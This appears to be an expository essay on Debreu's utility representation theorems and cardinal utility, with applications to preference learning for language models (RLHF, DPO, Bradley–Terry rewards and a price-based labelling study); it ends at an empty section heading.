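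The midpoints prevent bad gaps. Suppose we cut Z into a lower part A and an upper part B, where A has no largest member or B has no smallest. Then the numbers for A and the numbers for B come arbitrarily close to each other. Otherwise α < β, where α is the least upper bound of the numbers for A and β is the greatest lower bound of those for B. Choose a positive ε smaller than β − α, and go far enough down the list that the largest member of A so far has a number within ε of α and the smallest member of B so far has a number within ε of β. Some later member of Z falls between these two. The first to do so gets the midpoint of their numbers, which is within ε/2 of the midpoint of α and β and so lies strictly between α and β. This is impossible, because every member of Z is in A or B and so has a number that is at most α or at least β.

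Finally, for every s in S, let g(s) be the least upper bound of f(z) over all z in Z with z ≤ s. To see that g is strictly increasing, take s < s′. If S has no member between them, both are in Z, so g(s) = f(s) < f(s′) = g(s′). Otherwise Z has a member z strictly between them. If S has no member between s and z, then s is in Z and g(s) = f(s) < f(z). If S does have one, then Z has a further member z′ between s and z, so g(s) ≤ f(z′) < f(z). In both cases g(s) < f(z) ≤ g(s′).

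Any gap in the values of g divides Z into a part A, whose members have numbers below the gap, and a part B, whose members have numbers above it. Since the numbers for A and B do not come arbitrarily close, A has a largest member a and B has a smallest member b. The gap therefore runs from f(a) to f(b). Because g takes both values, the gap is open.

*Useful topologies and separable systems* sketches another proof that a continuous utility function exists. Ouwehand's proof keeps the jumps and controls their endpoints, while this one fills each of the countably many jumps with a copy of the rationals. The enlarged ranking is still countable and has a member between any two others, so it has the same order as the rationals from 0 to 1. Least upper bounds then extend the numbers to all the options. Herden and Mehta (1996) showed that the gap lemma and Debreu's theorem on continuous utility functions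 imply each other, and that the theorem also follows from a classical result of Alexandroff and Urysohn on when a topology comes from a distance.

The lemma also implies a result that goes beyond the two theorems of 1954, namely that a continuous weak order has a continuous utility function if and only if it has any utility function. By the order-density theorem, such a function exists exactly when the order has a countable order-dense set. Varma proves the step from an order-dense set to a continuous utility function using only the order of the real numbers, without distances or arithmetic.

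### The proof along the diagonal

The argument is simpler for bundles of goods, or lists of scores, if more is better. Let the options be lists x = (x₁, ..., xₙ) of non-negative numbers. Suppose that ≿ is a continuous weak order and that x ≻ y whenever every number in x is larger than the corresponding number in y. Wold's utility u(x) is the number t for which x ~ (t, ..., t).

To show that such a t exists, consider two sets of numbers t ≥ 0. The first contains each t for which (t, ..., t) is at least as good as x, and the second contains each t for which x is at least as good as (t, ..., t). Both sets are closed because the preference is continuous. The first contains every t larger than all the numbers in x. The second contains 0, because x with any small positive amount added to each entry is better than (0, ..., 0), so by continuity x is at least as good as (0, ..., 0). Every t is in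 at least one of the sets because the preference is complete. The half-line of non-negative numbers is connected, so two non-empty closed sets that cover it must share a member, which is the required t. There is only one such t because a larger t gives a better list.

The function u represents the preference because x ≿ y holds exactly when (u(x), ..., u(x)) ≿ (u(y), ..., u(y)), which holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). It is also continuous. For any t ≥ 0, the options with utility at most t are those at most as good as (t, ..., t). They form a closed set, so the options with utility above t form an open set. By the same reasoning, the options with utility below t also form an open set. The values of u have no gaps that need removing, since every t ≥ 0 is the utility of the list (t, ..., t).

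Suppose a reviewer ranks responses by 3s + h, where s is safety and h is helpfulness. A response with s = 0.8 and h = 0.4 scores 2.8, the same as a response with 0.7 on both, so its utility is 0.7. In general, u(s, h) = (3s + h)/4.

Alcantud and Mehta, in *Constructive Utility Functions on Banach spaces*, note that this is only a special case of Wold's argument. In an appendix, Wold sketched a proof under a weaker assumption about more being better, which Beardon and Mehta made rigorous in 1994. Alcantud and Mehta also describe a method, published by Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn in 1971, that does not need a diagonal. It applies when every option has a better one arbitrarily close to it. The method uses a fixed option x₀. The utility of any option x at least as good as x₀ is the distance from x₀ to the nearest option at least as good as x. An extension covers the options worse than x₀. For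 the reviewer, with x₀ = (0, 0), the response above has a utility of 2.8/√10, or about 0.89, since the nearest equally good response is (0.84, 0.28).

In spaces with infinitely many dimensions, a nearest option may not exist. Alcantud and Mehta avoid this problem by assuming, among other things, that for every option x, the options at least as good as x form a closed convex set, and that the unit ball of the space is round rather than flat-sided. Each set then has exactly one point nearest to x₀, and the distance formula gives a continuous utility function. Unlike Debreu's general proof, these methods give an explicit formula.

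The reviewer's two utilities, 0.7 and about 0.89, represent the same ranking equally well. Continuity does not make utility cardinal. If u is a continuous utility function for a preference, so is f(u(x)) for every continuous, strictly increasing f. On a connected space, applying such functions f to any one continuous utility function gives all the others for the same preference. Debreu's results from 1958 and 1960, in which differences between utilities are meaningful, need further assumptions.

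### Why continuity alone is too weak

Every weak order is continuous in its order topology. This is the topology whose open sets are built, by finite intersections and arbitrary unions, from the set of options strictly better than x and the set strictly worse than x, for every x. Debreu called a topology natural for a preference if the preference is continuous in it. Every natural topology therefore includes all the open sets of the order topology.

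The safety officer's lexicographic ranking of the unit square is therefore continuous in its own order topology. The square is also connected in this topology, because the ranking has two properties. First, there is always another response between two different ones. If their safety levels differ, any response with a safety level in between lies between them. If their safety levels are the same, any response at that level with a helpfulness score in between does. Second, every non-empty set of responses has a least upper bound. Let s be the least upper bound of the safety levels in the set. If some response in the set has safety s, the bound is (s, h), where h is the least upper bound of the helpfulness scores of the set's responses at that level. Otherwise, it is (s, 0).

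Now suppose the square splits into two disjoint, non-empty open sets U and V. Choose u in U and v in V, naming the sets so that v ≻ u. Let w be the least upper bound of the members of U that rank between u and v. If w is in U, then U contains responses slightly better than w that are still worse than v, so w is not an upper bound. If w is in V, then V contains all the responses slightly worse than w, so one of those would be a smaller upper bound. Both cases contradict the definition of w, so the square is connected.

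The ranking is thus a continuous weak order on a connected space, but it has no utility function of any kind. The space is not separable. For each safety level s, the responses (s, h) with h strictly between 0 and 1 form an open set, since they are the responses better than (s, 0) and worse than (s, 1). There are uncountably many such sets, and no two overlap. A dense set must have a member in each of them, so it cannot be countable. For the same reason, the space is not second countable.

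Summaries of these results sometimes omit separability. Uyanik and Khan state Eilenberg's theorem for connected spaces without mentioning it. The officer's ranking, which has no ties, is a counterexample to that version, but the theorem is correct if the space is also separable. Droganova and Iliev (2013), in *On the Preference Relations with Negatively Transitive Asymmetric Part. I*, prove that if a ranking without ties is connected and separable in its order topology, a continuous, strictly increasing function maps it onto an interval with endpoints 0 and 1. This proof does not need the gap lemma because the function covers the whole interval.

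No topology on the square meets all the conditions of either of Debreu's theorems, because the officer's ranking would then have a utility function, and it has none. With the usual topology, the square is connected, separable and second countable, but the ranking is not continuous. With the order topology, the ranking is continuous, but the square is neither separable nor second countable.

Second countability is sufficient but not necessary, as the policies for every temperature show. In 1991, Gerhard Herden called a topology useful if every continuous weak order on it has a continuous utility function. *The structure of useful topologies* characterises these topologies by a condition that requires second countability only in certain simpler topologies, generated by families of open sets.

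### When only half of continuity holds

The ward manager's preference meets only half of the definition of continuity in the usual topology of the square. It is upper semicontinuous, meaning that for every x, the options at least as good as x form a closed set. If x is an acceptable response with helpfulness k, this set consists of the responses with safety of at least 0.9 and helpfulness of at least k. If x is an unacceptable response with helpfulness k, the set consists of all acceptable responses and all responses with helpfulness of at least k. Both sets are closed because a response with safety of exactly 0.9 counts as acceptable.

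In 1963 the economist Trout Rader showed that on a second countable space, every upper semicontinuous weak order has an upper semicontinuous utility function. This is a function u for which the options with u(x) ≥ t form a closed set, for every t. A utility function of some kind is easy to write down. With the countable list B₁, B₂, B₃, ... of open sets, let

u(x) = the sum of 2^(−n) over all n such that every option in Bₙ is worse than x.

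If x ≿ y, then every Bₙ that counts for y also counts for x, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≻ y, then the options worse than x form an open set that contains y, so some Bₙ contains y and consists only of options worse than x. This Bₙ counts for x but not for y, because y is not worse than itself, so u(x) > u(y). The gap lemma then makes the function upper semicontinuous, by the half of the earlier argument about utilities below t.

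This formula measures the set of options worse than x by adding up the weights of the open sets contained in it. *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist* instead assigns sizes to certain sets and covers the worse options with countably many of them. The utility of x is the greatest lower bound of the total size over all such coverings.

The manager's utility function given earlier is already upper semicontinuous, so its jump at the pass mark does not prevent the manager from finding a best response. An upper semicontinuous weak order has a best option in every non-empty, closed and bounded set of score lists. Without upper semicontinuity, there may be no best option. Suppose a doctor considering doses from 0 to 1 prefers larger doses, but regards a dose of exactly 1 as toxic and ranks it last. The doses at least as good as 0.5 run from 0.5 up to but not including 1.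 This set is not closed, so the ranking is not upper semicontinuous. The ranking has a utility function, for instance x for each dose x below 1 and −1 for a dose of 1, but it has no best dose, because for every dose below 1 there is a better one.

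## What do differences between utility numbers mean?

Debreu's theorems of 1954 guarantee a utility function, but only the order of its values is meaningful, not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose a chatbot can give three responses to a question about combining two medicines. Response A gives the right answer with the reasons, B refers the patient to a pharmacist, and C gives a wrong answer. A pharmacist ranks them A ≻ B ≻ C. The utilities 3, 2, 0 and 9, 2, 0 both represent this ranking.

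Now she has to choose between a chatbot that always gives B and one that gives A half the time and C the other half. If she goes by average utility, she chooses B with the first set of numbers, because 2 is more than (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, but the gamble with the second, because (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 is more than 2. Her ranking of the three responses doesn't determine which chatbot she prefers, and the 1954 theorems use only that ranking.

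A cardinal utility allows much less freedom in choosing the numbers. A cardinal utility u can be replaced only by αu + β, where α is positive, just as a Fahrenheit temperature is 1.8 times the Celsius temperature plus 32. This multiplies every difference by α, so the ratio of two differences stays the same. The difference between C and B is twice the difference between B and A in the first set of numbers, but two sevenths of it in the second, so the two sets are different cardinal utilities.

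Baccelli and Mongin (2016) call the doctrine that accepts only ordinal utility functions "ordinalism", and distinguish several kinds of cardinalism by which part of that doctrine each kind rejects. They credit Patrick Suppes with a kind in which utility represents differences in preference but keeps an empirical link to choices. One could ask people about such differences directly. In Fishburn's wording, the question is whether a person's difference in preference between two alternatives is less than, equal to or greater than their difference between two others. But there are also ways to get cardinal utility from choices alone.

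### Choices between lotteries

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries, which give each outcome with a known probability. Write pL + (1 − p)N for the lottery that leads to lottery L with probability p and to lottery N otherwise. They assumed that the preference over lotteries is a weak order and has two further properties:

- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then M ~ pL + (1 − p)N for some probability p.
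- Independence: L ≿ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every p above 0.

A preference meets these conditions if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that one lottery is preferred to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. This u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

When there are finitely many outcomes, we can find u by asking about simple gambles. Let A be the best outcome and C the worst, with A ≻ C, and set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. For any other outcome x, continuity implies that there is a probability p at which x is exactly as good as a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Let u(x) = p. Independence lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. The result is a gamble between only A and C, and its probability of A equals the expected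 utility of the original lottery. Independence also implies that a larger chance of A is better, so the lottery with the higher expected utility is preferred.

The same gambles show why u is unique up to rescaling and adding a constant. If the expected value of another function v also represents the preference, then v(x) = p·v(A) + (1 − p)·v(C). Since p = u(x), this equals v(C) + (v(A) − v(C))·u(x), which has the form αu + β.

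If the pharmacist is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, her utilities for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0 when p is 2/3, and 9, 2 and 0 when p is 2/9. The step from C to B divided by the step from B to A equals p/(1 − p), the odds of getting A in that gamble. Utility differences therefore describe how she trades one risk against another, and need not measure how pleased or distressed she would be.

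Even for lotteries, the ranking alone does not make utility cardinal. If U is the expected utility of a lottery, 10 to the power U ranks all lotteries the same way. The expected utility theorem gives a cardinal utility only because it requires the utility of a lottery to be the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

The continuity condition differs from Debreu's, and it can fail even with three outcomes. Suppose the pharmacist prefers whichever chatbot has the lower probability of a wrong answer, however small the difference, and uses the probability of A only to break ties. Then she prefers B to every gamble between A and C that has any chance of C, so no p makes her indifferent between B and the gamble. A utility function can still represent her ranking of A, B and C, but none can represent her ranking of lotteries, because that ranking is lexicographic, like the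 safety officer's, and its first criterion varies continuously.

In *Cardinal Utility for Even-chance Mixtures of Pairs of Sure Prospects*, Debreu (1959) used only gambles {x, y} that give an even chance of x or y. The outcomes must form a connected and separable space, and the preference over gambles must be a continuous weak order. The preference must also satisfy {a, b″} ≿ {a″, b} whenever {a, b′} ≿ {a′, b} and {a′, b″} ≿ {a″, b′}. Under these conditions there is a cardinal utility function u such that {a, b} ≿ {c, d} exactly when u(a) + u(b) ≥ u(c) + u(d).

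If the space of outcomes is connected, even-chance gambles are enough to measure utility, without gambles at other probabilities. With only three outcomes A, B and C, comparing B with an even chance of A or C shows only whether B's utility is above or below the midpoint between those of A and C. In a connected space, some outcome lies exactly at that midpoint, others lie halfway between it and each end, and so on. We can use these successive midpoints to locate the utility of every outcome as precisely as we like.

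### Options with several attributes

Cardinal utility can also come from trade-offs between attributes, without any gambles. Suppose each option is a list of scores (x₁, ..., xₙ) and the preference is a continuous weak order. The attributes are independent if changing the scores that two options share, in the same way for both, never changes their ranking. An attribute matters if changing it alone can make an option better or worse.

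In his 1960 paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, Debreu proved that if at least three attributes matter, they are independent exactly when the preference has an additive utility

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + ... + uₙ(xₙ).

*On representation of preferences à la Debreu* (Castagnoli, De Donno and colleagues, 2023) states the theorem for the case where higher scores are better. The functions u₁, ..., uₙ are unique up to a separate constant for each and one positive multiplier for all of them. Because the functions share the multiplier, rescaling them doesn't change the size of a gain in safety relative to a gain in helpfulness.

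When only two attributes matter, independence does not guarantee an additive utility. Suppose a reviewer scores safety s and helpfulness h from 0 to 3 and ranks responses by s + h + s²h. The attributes are independent, because more of either is better at every level of the other. But no additive utility f(s) + g(h) represents this ranking.

The pair (1, 0) ties with (0, 1), because both score 1, and (3, 0) ties with (0, 3), because both score 3. With an additive utility, the first tie would give f(1) − f(0) = g(1) − g(0), and the second f(3) − f(0) = g(3) − g(0). Subtracting the first equation from the second gives f(3) − f(1) = g(3) − g(1), so (3, 1) would tie with (1, 3). But (3, 1) scores 13 and (1, 3) scores 7, so no additive utility represents these preferences.

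The Thomsen condition requires the last tie to follow whenever the first two hold. The hexagon condition requires this only when the middle option also ties with (3, 0) and (0, 3), as (1, 1) does in this example. Debreu relied on a geometric theorem that G. Thomsen proved under differentiability assumptions and Wilhelm Blaschke proved in general. The theorem is about three families of curves, here the lines of equal safety, the lines of equal helpfulness and the indifference curves. An additive utility exists exactly when we can stretch the plane so that each family becomes a set of parallel straight lines.

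The six responses (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 3), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 0) form a hexagon around (1, 1). Each side should be horizontal, vertical or part of an indifference curve. This reviewer is not indifferent between (1, 3) and (3, 1), so the hexagon does not close.

A third attribute makes the extra condition unnecessary. Suppose the reviewer also scores clarity, all three attributes are independent, and the earlier ties hold at clarity level c₀. Suppose too that raising clarity from c₀ to c₁ is worth exactly as much as raising helpfulness from 0 to 1, so (0, 1, c₀) ~ (0, 0, c₁). Then

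(1, 3, c₀) ~ (0, 3, c₁) ~ (3, 0, c₁) ~ (3, 1, c₀).

(1, 0, c₀) and (0, 0, c₁) are equally good because both tie with (0, 1, c₀). Independence lets us raise the helpfulness they share to 3, so (1, 3, c₀) ~ (0, 3, c₁). Similarly, raising the shared clarity in (0, 3, c₀) ~ (3, 0, c₀) to c₁ gives (0, 3, c₁) ~ (3, 0, c₁), and raising the shared safety in (0, 0, c₁) ~ (0, 1, c₀) to 3 gives (3, 0, c₁) ~ (3, 1, c₀). Together, these three ties show that (1, 3) and (3, 1) tie at clarity c₀, as an additive utility requires. The argument uses the step in clarity from c₀ to c₁ to compare steps in the other two attributes.

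This argument needs a clarity level c₁ that produces an exact tie, which coarse ratings may not provide. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* calls an attribute solvable if it can be adjusted to produce such ties. Deriving an additive utility from independence alone requires at least three solvable attributes, or two if the Thomsen condition also holds. Continuity is easier to obtain for additive utilities than for ordinal ones. A continuous preference can have ordinal utility functions that jump, but Wakker (1988) proved in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* that, apart from trivial cases, an additive utility for a continuous preference on a product of connected spaces is continuous.

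The attributes can also be amounts of money a person receives in different states of the world. Castagnoli and colleagues describe someone who values payments y₁, ..., y₆ on the six faces of a die by the sum y₁ + 2y₂ + ... + 6y₆. She may think the die is fair and value money on face i at 6i per unit, or she may value money at 21 per unit on every face and think face i has probability i/21. Both interpretations give the same sum, so the theorem does not separate how likely she thinks a state is from how much she cares about money in that state.

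One person can also have two different cardinal utilities, one derived from her trade-offs and the other from her choices between lotteries. Suppose the pharmacist's additive utilities for A, B and C are 9, 4 and 0, and she ranks lotteries by the expected square root of the additive utility. Her lottery utilities are then 3, 2 and 0. The step from B to A is larger than the step from C to B in additive utility (5 versus 4) but smaller in lottery utility (1 versus 2). Her preferences are consistent, and each set of differences correctly describes a different kind of choice.

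### How often a person makes each choice

People do not always choose the same way when they face the same pair twice. Let p(a, b) be the frequency with which a person chooses a over b. Debreu gave three conditions on these frequencies:

- Completeness: p(a, b) + p(b, a) = 1.
- Quadruple condition: p(a, b) ≤ p(c, d) exactly when p(a, c) ≤ p(b, d).
- Continuity: if q lies between p(a, b) and p(a, d), then p(a, c) = q for some option c.

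If these hold, there is a function u such that p(a, b) ≤ p(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≤ u(c) − u(d). A larger difference in utility thus corresponds to a more consistent choice, and u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

This theorem appeared in 1957 in Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, a discussion paper of the Cowles Foundation, an economics research centre at Yale, though some summaries date it to 1960. The 1960 paper, which has a Cowles version from July 1959, covers random choice again and uses the hexagon result to treat it together with lotteries and independent attributes.

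The Bradley–Terry model, which many alignment methods use, is a special case with a definite formula:

p(a, b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of u(a) − u(b). This function is strictly increasing, so p(a, b) ≤ p(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≤ u(c) − u(d). Rearranging gives u(a) − u(c) ≤ u(b) − u(d), which holds exactly when p(a, c) ≤ p(b, d). So the model satisfies the quadruple condition. It also satisfies completeness, because the values of the logistic function at t and −t add to 1. It satisfies continuity if u takes every value in some interval, but not if there are only a few options with different utilities.

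With few options, the formula takes the place of the continuity condition in Debreu's theorem. Solving it for the difference gives u(a) − u(b) = ln(p(a, b)/p(b, a)), so a single frequency strictly between 0 and 1 determines the difference in utility between two options. The pharmacist's two sets of utilities represent the same ranking, but under this formula they predict different choice frequencies.

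| Choice | Frequency with utilities 3, 2, 0 | Frequency with utilities 9, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73.1% | 99.91% |
| B over C | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| A over C | 95.3% | 99.99% |

We can add a constant to every Bradley–Terry utility without changing the choice frequencies, but we can't double the utilities without changing them. If A has utility 3 and B has utility 2, doubling both raises the frequency of choosing A over B from 73.1% to 88.1%. The scale of the utilities therefore reflects how consistently the person chooses, and a more attentive person with the same priorities gets larger numbers.

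Choice frequencies don't measure strength of preference if the person never wavers. Suppose the pharmacist always chooses A over B, B over C and A over C. Then p(A, C) ≤ p(A, B), because both are 1. The quadruple condition would then require p(A, A) ≤ p(C, B), but p(A, A) is 1/2 and p(C, B) is 0. So someone who always chooses according to a strict ranking of three options has an ordinal utility but not one of Debreu's kind.

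### Can comparisons of responses identify the best model?

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that developers collect the wrong kind of data for AI alignment. Two common methods learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains a language model to get high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Whitfill and Slocum claim that no method that learns from such comparisons can always find the language model its developer likes best.

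A language model can be treated as a rule that assigns to each prompt a lottery over responses. If the developer's preference over models is a weak order that satisfies the continuity and independence axioms for lotteries, she ranks models by the sum, over all prompts x and responses y, of the probability that the model gives y in reply to x times a reward r(x, y). The reward is unique up to adding a constant for each prompt and multiplying all rewards by the same positive number. Debreu's additive theorem gives the same kind of uniqueness, with attributes in place of prompts.

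The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. For example, the first model might do better on a medical prompt and the second on a style prompt. A developer who assigns a reward gap of 2 to the medical prompt and 1 to the style prompt prefers the first model. A developer who reverses these numbers prefers the second. Both give the same answers when they compare responses to the same prompt. An algorithm given only those answers must therefore return the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them.

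A single prompt is enough to reach the same conclusion. With the utilities 3, 2, 0, the pharmacist prefers the chatbot that always gives B, and with 9, 2, 0 she prefers the one that gives A or C with equal chances. In both cases she ranks A above B and B above C. The argument requires only two people who agree about individual responses and disagree about models, so it also doesn't depend on the expected-utility form.

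It does need a conflict between prompts or outcomes. If some feasible model gives the best available response to every prompt, rankings within each prompt are enough to identify it as the best model. To show that conflicts arise in practice, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. Training therefore traded off some examples against others, although a higher DPO loss does not necessarily mean that the developer likes the response less.

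The argument also depends on which things people compare. If the developer says which of the two models she prefers, her answer is also ordinal, and it settles the choice between them. Enough comparisons between models, including mixtures of models, would determine r up to the constants and the common multiplier. The data lack comparisons that involve a trade-off, and such comparisons can be ordinal. Whitfill and Slocum object to asking for them on practical grounds, since a labeller might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3. They suggest choices between lotteries as a topic for future work.

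Finally, the proof assumes that each answer depends only on which response the person prefers, with no noise. If answers instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, the two possible pharmacists produce different data, because one chooses A over B about 73 times in 100 and the other almost always does. An algorithm can still reach the wrong conclusion by chance from a finite sample, but the probability of this goes to zero as the sample grows.

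Whitfill and Slocum give three replies to the use of frequencies. They first imagine two pairs of responses. In one pair, the only difference is that one response has an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. People would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would give both improvements about the same value.

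Large utility differences matter most for safety but are the hardest to measure, partly for statistical reasons. Under the model, people choose the worse response about once in 1,100 comparisons when the difference is 7 and about once in 8,100 when it is 9, so telling the two apart takes thousands of repetitions. Intermediate options can help, though they don't remove the problem. If a third response lies halfway across a difference of 7, people choose the worse response in each half about once in 34 comparisons, and the two smaller differences can be added to estimate the whole.

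The other part of the difficulty is that, even with unlimited data and a quadruple condition that held perfectly, the resulting utility would measure how reliably people recognise the better response, not how much better it is. A spelling mistake may be easy to notice but unimportant, while two pieces of medical advice may be hard to tell apart but lead to very different outcomes. RLHF averages this utility over a language model's possible outputs, as if it were a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Debreu's theorem on frequencies does not justify this averaging, which needs the extra assumption that the two cardinal utilities agree. They disagree across prompts, for instance, if labellers choose more consistently on some topics than on others that matter just as much.

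Their second reply is that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, which is too few to compute a frequency. This is true of each pair alone, but a reward model can pool evidence from similar responses if it assumes their utilities are related.

Third, the strengths of preference they measured are more concentrated around the centre than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails. This is weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because the model restricts the randomness of choices within a pair, not how utility differences are spread across the pairs in a dataset.

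### Measuring strength in money

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labellers for the most they would pay to get the better response in place of the worse one. At that price, the labeller is indifferent between paying for the better response and keeping the money with the worse one. This adds money as an attribute and uses it to find a tie, much as the reviewer used clarity. The price gives the difference r(x, y′) − r(x, y) if utility is linear in money and the value of money does not depend on the response, which they assume throughout. Under these assumptions, they prove that fitting a reward function to complete and exact price data leads to the most preferred feasible model.

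The CardinalPrefs dataset contains over 25,000 judgements from five labellers, who were undergraduates or experienced freelancers. The prompts and responses came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The labellers reported that giving a price took roughly 6–10% longer than giving a plain comparison. They earned about $15 an hour and did not pay the prices they stated. Some of the judgements compare each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of using money. In a small separate check, the labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

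To test whether the prices add information, Whitfill and Slocum trained one language model with DPO and another with a version they call CDPO, which fits the prices instead of wins and losses. On held-out data, the CDPO model's squared error in predicting prices was 55.92% smaller than the DPO model's. We should expect some advantage, since only the CDPO model was trained on prices.

A more direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Each method used only judgements about individual prompts to decide which model in a pair to put more weight on. CDPO favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90.27% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. Plain comparisons were therefore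 enough most of the time, but prices helped when the methods disagreed. The measured gain may be too large, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising.

They also ran a simulation in which an existing reward model supplied the true utilities. CDPO reached a mean reward 50% higher than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. But CDPO was given the exact differences in utility, whereas DPO was given only their signs, without the noise that would let the frequency of choices reveal the strength of preferences. The simulation therefore shows how much exact cardinal data help when choices are perfectly consistent, but not how well noisy comparisons would have worked.

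The two methods produced the following results with the real labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, rated how important each improvement was and classified it as a matter of substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
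| Preferred response, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO got about as many comparisons right as DPO, but more of those with high prices and fewer of those about style. One would expect this if the prices carry information about importance. The evidence is modest, however, because Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error, and the results depend on a setting that controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. At one value of this setting, CDPO got 65% right and DPO 50%, but both did worse than guessing at another value, with 34% right.

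## What does ranking candidates in alignment need from the theorem?

In AI alignment, a candidate is anything a system might output or do, such as a response, a policy or a plan. How much of Debreu's work we need to rank candidates by a utility function depends on how many candidates there are and on whether the system uses only their order or also the differences between their utilities.

### Texts are countable

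A chatbot that generates a batch of responses to a prompt and scores each one is ranking a finite set, so completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function.

They are also enough for the set of all possible responses. A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. There are finitely many sequences of each length, so we can list those with one token, then those with two, and so on. Every finite text appears on this list, and the weighted sum for countable sets gives a utility function. The same argument works for pairs of a prompt and a response. Whitfill and Slocum assume that there are only finitely many prompts and responses, which is true of any system that limits their length.

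Even the safety officer therefore has a utility function over texts, because countably many texts can have only countably many safety scores.

Knowing that a utility function exists does not help us predict its values. If the pharmacist has ranked 1,000 responses, completeness and transitivity still allow the next response to go anywhere in her ranking. A reward model can predict where it will go only by assuming that similar responses have similar utilities, which requires a notion of similarity.

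### Embedding spaces

A reward model usually converts a prompt x and a response y into an embedding φ(x, y), a list of numbers, and computes the reward from it. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) write this as r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y)) in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They point out that φ determines which responses the reward model can tell apart, whereas most research on combining people's preferences in RLHF assumes a fixed, finite set of responses.

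In one of their examples, three responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the embedding keeps only the first feature, the first and third responses get the same reward, whatever g is. Someone who prefers the third to the first still has a utility function over the responses, but the reward model cannot express any such function. The reward model can represent a stakeholder's preference only if she is indifferent between any two responses with the same embedding.

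The possible embeddings fill a continuous space, where a complete and transitive preference may have no utility function. If the preference is also continuous, Debreu's theorem for second-countable spaces gives a continuous utility function, because embeddings are lists of d real numbers and the space of such lists is second-countable. If a sequence of candidates converges to a candidate a, their scores then converge to the score of a.

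Continuity is a weak form of "similar candidates get similar scores", because it does not limit how quickly scores can change. For example, replacing the jump in the ward manager's utility at a safety score of 0.9 with a very steep rise from 0.8999 to 0.9 would make the function continuous. Whether continuity is a reasonable assumption also depends on the embedding. The instructions "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, but one may be safe and the other dangerous. A reward that changes slowly can give them very different scores only if the embedding places them far apart.

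### Policies

When developers compare whole language models, the candidates are policies, which assign probabilities to the possible responses to each prompt. Even with one prompt and two responses, there are uncountably many policies, one for each probability of giving the first response. With finitely many prompts and responses, a policy is a finite list of probabilities. The set of these lists is connected and second countable, so both of Debreu's 1954 theorems apply, and every continuous weak order over policies has a continuous utility function.

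The utility function in Debreu's theorem need not be an average of rewards. Suppose a developer cares about two prompts and ranks policies by the chance that both replies are safe. If the replies are independent, this chance is p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the first and second replies are safe. The ranking is continuous, but no average of rewards represents it, because an average would have straight indifference lines in p₁ and p₂, and those of p₁p₂ are curved.

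Whitfill and Slocum rule out such cases with the independence axiom. They adapt a theorem about choice under uncertainty, treating prompts as states of the world and responses as outcomes. They do not assume that an outcome has the same value in every state, since a good response to one prompt may be bad for another.

Continuity also guarantees a best candidate when the set of candidates is compact, which for finite lists of numbers means closed and bounded. Suppose there were no best candidate. Then every candidate would be worse than some other candidate y, so the sets "worse than y" would together cover the whole set. These sets are open, so by compactness finitely many of them, say those for y₁, ..., yₖ, would also cover it. But the best of y₁, ..., yₖ is not worse than any of them, so none of these sets contains it, which is a contradiction. This proof uses only the ranking, so there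 can be a best candidate even if there is no utility function.

Whitfill and Slocum assume that the feasible models form a compact set. This can fail, because language models usually compute probabilities with a formula that makes them all positive. If a developer wants a model to give response A as often as possible, no model is best, because each gives A with a probability below 1 and another always gives it more often. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so they can hold only finitely many models, and one of these must be best. Treating the set of models as continuous is an idealisation that makes the mathematics easier.

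The table summarises what is sufficient in each case.

| Candidates | Enough for a utility function | When a best candidate must exist |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of responses | Weak order | Always |
| All finite texts | Weak order | Not guaranteed: someone may always prefer a longer text |
| Points in an embedding space | Continuous weak order | If the set is closed and bounded |
| Policies over finitely many prompts and responses | Continuous weak order | If the set is closed |

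### How two papers use the theorem

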